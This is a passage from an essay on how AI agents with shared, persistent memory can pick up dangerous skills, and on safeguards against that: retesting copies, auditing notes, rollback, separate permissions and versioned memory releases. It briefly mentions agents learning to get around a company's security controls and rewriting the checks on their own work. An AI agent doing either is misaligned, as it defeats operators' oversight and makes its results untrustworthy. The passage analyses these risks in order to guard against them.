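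The model would have failed these tasks if tested alone. The skill was harmless here, but an agent could learn to get around a company's security controls in the same way. The model's general ability limits what such notes can achieve, and a thorough tester can estimate that limit by giving the model good instructions. But the tester can't anticipate everything agents will discover about every workplace.

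Developers' safety frameworks set thresholds at which a company must take additional precautions. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes one for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks METR's assessment and the policy indicate that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. Such a threshold concerns the pace of research across a whole company. A customer's agent learning one dangerous procedure would not trigger it, so operators need other safeguards for what their agents learn.

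### Testing, auditing and undoing what agents learn

The most direct safeguard is to test agents again after they have learned. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) does this in an experiment with simulated markets, testing each agent before any learning and after each of five opportunities to update its memory. The tests measure whether the agent handles new tasks, keeps its earlier skills and revises outdated rules. Such testing is easier with agents than with people because an operator can copy an agent with its memory, test the copy on dangerous tasks, and delete the copy without affecting the original.

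Test results are hard to keep current because a shared memory can change every second, while METR's time-horizon evaluations typically take at least one to two weeks. The model's developer may also have no access to customers' memory stores, each of which holds different lessons. Operators will have to retest at intervals, or whenever a store has changed by more than a set amount, and focus on the most dangerous skills.

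Small errors can build up between tests. Clark calculates that if a method for keeping AI systems safe is 99.9% accurate in each generation, its accuracy falls to about 95% after 50 generations and 61% after 500. This is the retention formula with λ = 0.999. The calculation assumes that nobody corrects errors along the way, but regular tests are meant to catch them so that they can be corrected.

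People can also audit the memory for suspicious instructions because the notes are in plain language, whereas nobody can read a model's weights that way. But *Object-Centric Environment Modeling for Agentic Tasks* (2026) points out that large collections of text memories are hard to validate and audit. An auditor might also approve several notes that are harmless individually but dangerous together. Pruning also makes auditing easier, since a person can read 83 entries in an afternoon.

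Rolling back an agent's memory to an earlier version quickly removes a dangerous skill, but it also removes everything useful the agent has learned since. It works only if the operator has noticed the problem and kept the old version. Wang proposes keeping a record for every change in how a team works, listing the evidence for it, the version it replaces, how long to monitor it, and when to undo it. Wang's design also separates permissions. In one test, a release manager could change how work was assigned but not how it was audited. Applying the same rule to agents would stop them from rewriting the checks on their own work.

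Limits on sharing slow the spread of a dangerous skill and give testers time to find it, but they also remove most of the benefit of pooling. In the earlier example, ten agents that learn entirely different things would each level off at 2,000 instead of at 20,000 together.

An operator could combine these safeguards by releasing the shared memory in versions, like software. Agents would work from the latest tested version and send new lessons to a queue. Testers would add the queued lessons to a copy of the agent, and if it passed their tests, every agent would receive them. Lessons would reach the agents a week or a month later, depending on the release schedule, and urgent corrections would need a faster route. In return, the operator would know which version each agent was using and what that version could do in the tests.
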